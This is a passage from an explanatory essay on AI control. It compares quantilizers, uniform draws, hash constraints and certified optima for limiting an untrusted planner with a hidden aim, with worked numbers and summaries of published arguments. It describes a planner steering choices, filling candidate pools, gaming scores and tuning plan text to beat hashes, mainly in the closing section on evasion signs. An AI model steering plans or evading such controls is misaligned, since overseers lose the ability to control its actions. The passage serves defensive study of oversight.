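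The maximizers exploited the score in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car game and at pinball, the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied in theory. They may have done worse because the networks only approximated the top fraction, and a smaller fraction leaves fewer games to learn from.

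### Learned imitations of trusted behaviour

Collecting enough real human plans is expensive, so designers would probably train a model to imitate people and use it as the base distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this can undo quantilization's protection. If people never take some disastrous action but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it 10% of the time. That is 100 times the model's probability, but no finite multiple of the human probability, which is zero.

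They show that even an ideal imitator has this flaw. It weighs every hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until some unprecedented event, and then pursue the maximum reward by any means. This takes only a slightly longer description than the hypothesis that people will never change, and no past data can rule it out, so the imitator has to give it some probability. A reward-seeking system can then wait for a new event and make that behaviour likely.

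More data barely helps. It rules out simple events that have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, a language model, played a student in a chat. They trained a second system, based on the same model, to play the teacher and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. Over the whole chat, the teacher could diverge from the original model by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others (a nat is 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. A separate model judged the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons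 with the 10-nat version and in 89% with the 20-nat version.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 1/22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence, so the imitation probably made silence too likely. But these limits are much looser than the values of q discussed above. If the imitation gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a million, a single draw with q = 0.1 raises it to at most one in 100,000. The objection applies much more strongly to small values of q and to quantilizing at every step.

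Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that considers every model of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0, it gets 0. As long as one of the models is correct, no action gets a higher probability than people actually give it, so a quantilizer's bound also holds relative to actual human behaviour. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability, which becomes rare over time. A quantilizer would need less help, since it only requires the lowest probabilities to add up to at least q.

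Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Comparing separately trained models is a rough substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models may fail to account for the same possibility.

### Average penalties and extreme errors

Developers usually train language models by maximizing a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The penalty, like a quantilizer, keeps the system close to trusted behaviour. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it doesn't offer the same protection if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare.

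Suppose the chance that a plan's score is too high by more than t points is 1/t². One plan in a million then has an error above 1,000 points. A system that chose such plans 1% of the time would raise its average score by at least 10 points without any real improvement. It would choose them 10,000 times as often as the base does, yet its KL divergence from the base would be only 0.12 bits, the same as for a quantilizer that drops the worst 8% of plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose them at most once in 100,000 draws. A system that chose rarer plans with even larger errors could get the same gain with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

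Quantilization still loses much of its benefit in this situation. Drawing from a smaller top fraction means requiring a higher score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, independent of true quality and more extreme than the differences in quality, plans above a very high score threshold are on average no better than plans drawn from the base distribution, because almost all of them scored that high through a large error. If errors are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases average true quality without limit.

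Whether the errors are independent of a plan's true quality matters as much as their size. In another of their examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for mediocre ones, though right on average. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre plans whose errors happen to be in their favor, and raising the cutoff doesn't help.

To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. A search for texts with unusually high rewards found only modest gains, on texts the chat model would almost never write. These results are reassuring about those two models, which were small even by 2024 standards. But light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality should not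 cause the rise and fall that other researchers have observed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent in practice.

Limiting the size of the reward prevents the extreme case for KL penalties but does little for a quantilizer, which uses only the order of the scores. A plan wrongly ranked first stays first whether its score is too high by 1 point or by 1,000.

### A planner that supplies the ingredients

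The bound holds for any score, including one written by a planner with a hidden aim. Even if the planner ranks all its favourites at the top, the chance of drawing one is at most 1/q times what it would be in a random draw from all the staff's plans. People can therefore let an untrusted planner rank plans written by trusted people, knowing the limit on its influence in advance.

The base distribution has to come from someone other than the planner. Otherwise, the planner can fill the top fraction with its favourite plans and guarantee that one is picked. Ordinary best-of-n has the same problem when the untrusted planner writes all the candidates, because if they all serve its hidden aim, so does the winner. The planner can also regain influence if it chooses q, draws the sample or picks the random number, so people need to fix these in advance.

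Keeping the planner out of the base distribution wastes much of its ability. If the staff would think of an excellent plan only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000, however highly the planner rates it. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own method, which they expect to allow performance better than human but far from the best possible.

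A compromise is to let the planner contribute a small share s of the base distribution. The quantilizer then selects the planner's plans at most s/q of the time. When q = 0.1, a 1% share limits them to 10% of selections, but with a 10% share, every selected plan could be the planner's.

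## Choosing a method for a given task

Every selection method reduces the planner's discretion, but it doesn't make the acceptable plans themselves safer. Before choosing a method, people need to know whether a typical acceptable plan would be safe if no one influenced which plan was selected.

Suppose a share u of the acceptable plans would do serious harm. If the planner aims to cause this harm, picking a plan by fair draw instead of letting the planner choose cuts the chance of harm from 100% to u. If u is 1 in 128, the chance falls to 0.78%. If nine plans in ten are harmful, it falls only to 90%, and people would do better to spend their effort on the review.

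### Plans that leave out a precaution

Fischer's argument in *How to safely use an optimizer* requires u to be tiny. A plan for taking over the world has to be clever in many places, so Fischer expects such plans to be extremely rare among those that pass. The writer Gwern objects in the comments that this covers only "sins of commission", in which the planner puts something harmful into the plan. A plan can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. A computer system is secure only if its builders close every gap, so most plans for building one would leave it insecure, even though nobody intended that.

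Gwern illustrates this with a company that asks its best AI model for a plan to cure cancer. The plan rents cloud computers, uses copies of the model to oversee parts of the work, and stores results and backups in databases. The company requests the plan dozens of times and gets much the same one each time. It also inspects the model's internal workings, finds nothing about taking over the world, and carries out the plan. Nobody has set passwords on the databases, and by the next day strangers have copied the model, stripped out its safety training and shared it with thousands of people. The model had information about this common mistake, but the plan left out passwords because they have nothing to do with curing cancer.

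No selection rule would have prevented this, because a draw among plans that all lack passwords produces a plan without passwords.

Fischer accepts the distinction but argues that removing adversarial selection is still a large gain, because the remaining threats are accidents and human hackers, and ordinary precautions work against those. For example, the company could have kept the model on a computer with no internet connection and carried out the plan on a different one. Gwern replies that people have connected language models to the internet anyway, and that humanity's competing factions and incentives are themselves a kind of superintelligent adversary. Fischer agrees that choosing plans differently doesn't solve that problem.

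Both sides are making what *Counting arguments in AI safety* calls a counting argument. Such an argument says that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. These arguments are often weak because the real process may not pick evenly from the space. A fair draw does pick evenly, so the chance of getting a particular flaw is the share of valid programs that have it, and that share differs from one kind of harm to another. Another commenter worries about a backdoor that works only through a compiler bug combined with a timing fault in the hardware. Fischer expects that to be very rare among valid programs, which is plausible because several unusual things have to coincide, whereas a missing password takes only one common lapse.

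People can estimate u for their own task. A hospital could draw 300 acceptable plans at random and have experts audit each one far more thoroughly than the routine review does. If they find no serious fault, u is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Fifty clean audits would show only that u is below about 6%. The planner must not choose the sample, and the audit will miss any faults that the experts can't recognise.

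If the audit finds a common fault, the review needs a check for it. Suppose 90% of plans leave the passwords out. If a check catches 99% of those plans, 8% of the plans that pass still have the fault. The check has to catch 99.9% to bring that figure below 1%, which is feasible for passwords but much harder for dangers that the users don't understand. One commenter compares this situation to giving James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

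### What one binary choice can do

Gwern also argues that common faults make even slight steering dangerous. In the example of the two databases, the planner steers the choice toward MongoDB, whose users Gwern thinks are more likely to leave a default password in place. It drops every candidate plan that uses PostgreSQL and truthfully praises MongoDB's flexibility. The reviewers see that all the plans use MongoDB, so they sign off.

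The objection was that two random survivors wouldn't give the planner this choice, so it must have far more than one bit. Fischer agrees and says that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it looks.

The two sides are measuring different quantities, the shift in the outcome and the amount of choice needed to produce it. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, a planner that always gets MongoDB raises the probability of that choice from 50% to 100%, which is one bit of steering. To do that by choosing among random survivors, it needs several of them. Two survivors include a MongoDB plan 75% of the time, and it takes seven to exceed 99%. Seven plans give the planner 2.8 bits of choice, so the objection is right about how much freedom it would need. But 2.8 bits is still very little, and a planner with no choice would get MongoDB half the time.

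A limit on bits therefore protects people much better against rare outcomes than against common ones. If two random plans survive, the chance that they include one of the planner's eight favourites in the running example is only about 1.6%. If half the plans share a detail, people should decide it themselves before the planner starts, for instance by requiring PostgreSQL or by requiring a fresh password on any database.

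### Very ambitious goals

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues that some goals may be so hard that most ways of reaching them are dangerous. He imagines drawing a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all possible plans that would succeed at something like inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because success at such a task usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat. Bensinger adds that everyday plans seem safe because they are weak, or because human minds produced them.

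Yudkowsky took a similar position in a 2021 discussion with Shah. He argued that the danger comes from the power of the work, so it makes little difference if an AI system only writes the plan and people carry it out.

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on why AI systems might seek power, disputes the reasoning behind the claim that most successful plans are dangerous. The claim requires a probability distribution over successful plans, and Turner argues that choosing one already assumes something about how an AI system picks them. A commenter defends the claim as a possible first explanation and compares it to two containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Closing the door leaves gas on both sides, because very few arrangements of the particles put nearly all of them on one side. A device that tracked every particle could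 trap nearly all of them on one side, but closing the door in the ordinary way won't. The commenter leaves open whether AI systems are like the door or the device.

In random selection, the people who run the draw choose the distribution, so it is no longer hypothetical. If Bensinger is right about a task, a uniform draw or a hash constraint would reliably select a lethal plan. But he may be wrong even about his own distribution, which favours short plans. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubts that short plans are more likely to be lethal, since a plan that takes over the world could well need a longer description than a harmless plan that also works.

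Another commenter points out that the plans an AI system predicts people would use differ greatly from the full set of plans that would work. This is a reason to prefer quantilization with a human base distribution. But people have never produced a working plan for a feat like brain emulation, so the base distribution would contain almost nothing useful for such a task.

Fischer responds by restricting the method to goals modest enough that a large share of the acceptable plans can succeed without dangerous steps, such as letting the planner out of its confinement. A request for 10³⁰ paperclips would not meet this condition. One commenter thinks the method looks very useful for modest goals but doubts it could ever apply to a feat large enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, because such feats usually involve technology that could itself take over the world.

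Yudkowsky would say that this restriction gives up everything that matters, because plans too weak to be dangerous are also too weak to save the world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggests some intermediate tasks, such as having an AI label the parts of a neural network so that people can understand it, or search for inputs that make another system misbehave. Yudkowsky had thought of similar ideas and considers them worth trying, but doesn't expect them to be enough. Shah is more hopeful, partly because a plan that people carry out themselves can cause a disaster only if it is complicated enough to fool them.

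They disagree about what it would take to prevent a catastrophe, and a hospital buying scanners doesn't have to settle that question. If people have reached similar goals by ordinary means, that is a practical sign that a goal is modest enough, because their past plans give some evidence about u.

### The running example under each method

Suppose the task is modest and 1,024 plans have passed a sound review. Their scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, and eight of them serve the planner's hidden aim. The table gives the chance of selecting one of those eight in two cases. In the first case, they are scattered at random among the scores. In the second, they have the top eight scores, either because the planner wrote the scoring rule or because it designed them to score well.

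| Method | Average score | Hidden aim, eight scattered | Hidden aim, eight at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice by the planner | 96 | 100% | 100% |
| Certified optimum | 100 | 0.78% | 100% |
| Uniform draw | 80 | 0.78% | 0.78% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16, uniform base | 98.8 | 0.78% | 12.5% |
| Hash constraint, m = 128 | 65 to 95 | at most 6.25% | at most 6.25% |

With free choice, the planner achieves its aim every time. The average of 96 assumes that the eight plans are scattered and that the planner submits the best-looking one. It could instead submit a plan that scores 60, which also passes, if that served its aim better.

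**A certified optimum** leaves the planner no choice and gives the users the full 100 points. The 0.78% chance that the top plan serves the aim only reflects what people know before anyone has calculated the scores. Once the score is fixed, the top plan either serves the aim or doesn't, and every rerun gives the same result. That figure therefore holds only if nobody who shares the aim influenced the score, its data or the tie-breaking rule.

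A **uniform draw** has an 8 in 1,024 chance of picking one of the planner's favourites, wherever they rank, because it ignores the score. The drawback is that the average score is 80. Both numbers depend on the pool containing every acceptable plan exactly once and on nobody being able to predict or change the random number. If the planner fills the pool with copies of its favourites or leaves out other acceptable plans, its chance of getting a favourite can rise to 50% or more.

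A **quantilizer** with a uniform base and q = 1/16 draws at random from the top 64 plans, which score between 97.5 and 100. If all eight favourites are among them, the chance of drawing one is 8/64 = 12.5%, or 16 times that of the uniform draw. If the favourites are scattered at random, the top 64 contain half of one on average, so the chance is 0.78%, the same as for the uniform draw. The people running it need a complete list of the plans or a way to sample evenly from all 1,024.

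**Hash constraint.** With m = 128, each plan has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving, so about eight plans remain and the planner has 3 bits of choice. The chance that at least one favourite survives is at most 8/128 = 6.25%. The chance that no plan survives is guaranteed to be at most 128/1,024 = 1/8, but this limit is pessimistic. If the 1,024 plans have all the possible ten-digit binary codes, seven random parity conditions rule out every plan about 6% of the time, and a completely random function does so about 0.03% of the time.

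The score under a hash constraint depends on which surviving plan the planner chooses to submit. With a completely random hash function, the best survivor averages about 95 and the worst about 65. The 6.25% figure also assumes that each plan has only one permitted text. Otherwise, the planner could reword its favourite plans to give them more chances to pass.

If people trust the score and can check the proof, the certified optimum is the best choice in this table. But if a bug moves one bad plan to the top of the ranking, the certified optimum selects it every time, while the quantilizer selects it 1.6% of the time and the uniform draw 0.1% of the time. The bad plan survives the hash constraint 0.8% of the time.

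To choose between the quantilizer and the uniform draw, people have to judge how bad the hidden aim would be. Let H be the number of points they would give up to avoid it. The quantilizer scores 18.8 points more and adds at most 11.7 percentage points of risk, so even in its worst case it is the better choice if H is below about 160.

They can also adjust q. The average score is about 100 − 20q, and the chance of the hidden aim is at most 1/(128q), so the guaranteed value is

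100 − 20q − H/(128q)

This is highest when q = √(H/2,560). If serving the aim would lose 10 points, the best q is 1/16. For a loss of 160 points it is 1/4, and from 2,560 points upwards the uniform draw is best.

### Matching the method to the task

The right method depends mostly on what people can check and whom they can trust to supply the ingredients.

| What people have | Method to try first |
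|---|---|
| A complete score and a proof of optimality they can check | Certified optimum, with a written tie-breaking rule |
| A useful but incomplete score and many plans from trusted people | Quantilizer |
| A sound review and a pool from independent sources | Uniform draw |
| A sound review, but only the planner can find acceptable plans | Hash constraint |
| A review that often passes unsafe plans | None until the review improves or the task gets easier |

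No score is complete, so whether to use a certified optimum depends on whether the score is still reliable for the highest-scoring plans. One test is to score plans for an old task, then show experts the ten highest-scoring plans mixed with ten from the middle, without the scores. If the experts would reject some of the top ten, the score is rewarding something it shouldn't. It may still be good enough for a quantilizer, which needs the top tenth or so of plans to be better than average but can tolerate a few bad ones.

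Linear problems have short proofs of optimality, but yes-or-no decisions can make the proof enormous. People should find out which case they have before announcing the rule, because if the rule is to use the best plan but plans are accepted without proof, the planner can still choose among them.

When a plan is chosen at random, where the candidates come from matters more than how the draw is run, because a draw is easy to do well. If the candidates come from several AI systems, people can check whether this adds real variety by comparing the plans each system produces separately for the same task. If only the planner can find acceptable plans, a hash constraint is better because it doesn't need a list of candidates.

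To trust a base distribution, the hospital needs evidence from past plans as well as trust in the staff who wrote them. Gwern's example is a warning because human staff forget passwords too. If a tenth of the staff's plans have a serious fault that the score doesn't penalize, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could select a faulty plan every time. The hospital should measure the fault rate in past plans, divide it by q, and decide whether that worst-case rate is acceptable.

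When a task is repeated, the choice of method depends on how the harm accumulates. Suppose the hospital makes the same choice 100 times, with the same plans and the same score. A certified optimum gives the same plan each time, so if the favourites are scattered, there is a 99.2% chance that it never serves the hidden aim and a 0.78% chance that it serves the aim all 100 times. A fresh uniform draw each time serves the aim equally often on average, but has a 54% chance of serving it at least once. If serving it once would be a disaster, such as a concealed way into the network, the certified optimum is safer. If the harm grows with the number of purchases, as when the planner favours a manufacturer, the draw avoids the small risk of giving that manufacturer every purchase.

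The fixed rule loses this advantage when the tasks differ, because each task then has its own winning plan and a separate 0.78% chance of a hit. To keep the chance of any hit in 100 different tasks below 1%, the chance per task would have to be about 0.01%, which is 78 times lower than a fair draw gives here. Only a better review can lower it that far, and it would have to remove all eight plans in almost every task, because even one left among about a thousand has a 0.1% chance of being drawn.

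Outsiders also have time to learn the rule when a task is repeated. A supplier that knows how the hospital scores offers can design one to come first narrowly each year. Choosing at random from the top tenth of offers makes this less profitable, because coming first no longer guarantees the contract.

### Combining methods

Adding a second method can often make up for what the first lacks. A random draw among certified near-optimal plans is useful when the score is good overall but differences of about a point are guesswork. In the running example, 26 plans lie within 1 point of the best. If the eight favourites are scattered, a planner that may choose freely among those 26 has a 19% chance of finding a favourite there. If it has to list all 26 and a beacon picks one, the chance that the chosen plan is a favourite falls to 0.78%, and the average score is still 99.5.

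This combination is a quantilizer with q of about 1/39, so its worst-case chance of selecting a favourite is high, at 31% if all eight favourites are among the 26 plans. Widening the tolerance to 2.5 points gives the 64 plans of the quantilizer in the table. The combination also requires a proof that the list is complete, because without one the planner can list only the plans it likes.

A hash constraint works well with a certificate. People apply the constraint first, then require the highest-scoring survivor and a proof that no other survivor scores higher. This removes the 3 bits of choice that the constraint alone leaves. The average score is about 95, and the chance that the chosen plan serves the hidden aim is 0.78% if the favourites are scattered. Even if the planner wrote the score, that chance can't exceed 6.25%, because a favourite has to survive the hash before its score matters.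 A quantilizer with q = 1/8 has the same limit and averages 97.5, but it needs a list of the plans or a way to sample from them.

Different parts of a plan can also have different rules. The hospital might require a certified optimum for the number of scanner hours, which its score measures well, and draw lots among the suppliers able to provide them. The planner still chooses any detail that neither rule covers, and three such details with four options each give it 6 bits of discretion.

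When typical plans are not quite safe enough, people can narrow the acceptable set before any random draw by checking general signs of danger, namely how much money a plan controls, how many systems it needs access to, and how hard it would be to undo. Fischer similarly suggests combining a goal with a penalty for side effects. This makes safety a factor in choosing among acceptable plans instead of leaving the choice to chance, though a poorly designed penalty may exclude the best plans.

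Having several methods available is a risk if someone can choose among them after seeing what each would select. With five methods, that person has up to 2.3 bits of choice. The choice of method therefore belongs in the same advance announcement as the score and the source of random numbers.

### Signs that someone is evading the method

Records give the clearest evidence of whether a draw was done properly. The organisers should be able to show when they fixed the list, the score and the method, and when the random number appeared. They should also keep a record of every attempt, including abandoned ones, because a draw that looks proper may have come after others that they discarded.

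A planner's requests to change the constraints also deserve attention. The planner may be right that the format is too strict, the tolerance too tight or m too high. But if it makes a request after seeing the task, the change could help it get a plan it favours. It is more suspicious still if the planner returns no plan for one type of task until people relax the constraint, yet solves other tasks of similar difficulty.

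Some evasion leaves traces in the plans. Odd spellings, unnecessary steps and strangely precise quantities may mean that the planner tuned the text to get a particular hash or position in alphabetical order. Reviewers can test this by rewriting the plan in the standard form and computing the hash again. If the plan no longer passes, the planner was using freedom that the standard form should have removed.

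Agreement among plans can also be a warning sign. In Gwern's story, the reviewers were reassured because every plan used the same database. If people would choose each of two databases half the time, ten independent plans would all agree only once in 512 cases. Unanimity doesn't prove a hidden aim, because AI systems with similar training often share habits. But it does show that the other database never had a real chance of being chosen, and people can correct this by asking for plans that use it.

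Auditors can compare outcomes over many tasks with what the rule predicts. If fair draws should serve a certain interest 0.78% of the time, there is about a 0.8% chance that they will serve it four or more times in 100 tasks. The auditors have to name that interest before they see the outcomes. If they search afterwards through 100 unrelated interests with the same 0.78% rate, there is a 55% chance that at least one will have been served four or more times by luck.

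Where people have allowed a planner some tolerance, they can find the exact optimum for a sample of past tasks and compare it with the planner's plans. If a solver simply stops early, without favoring any outcome, its plans should differ from the optimum in varied ways. If the extra money went to the same supplier nearly every time, the planner was probably using the tolerance to choose among acceptable plans.
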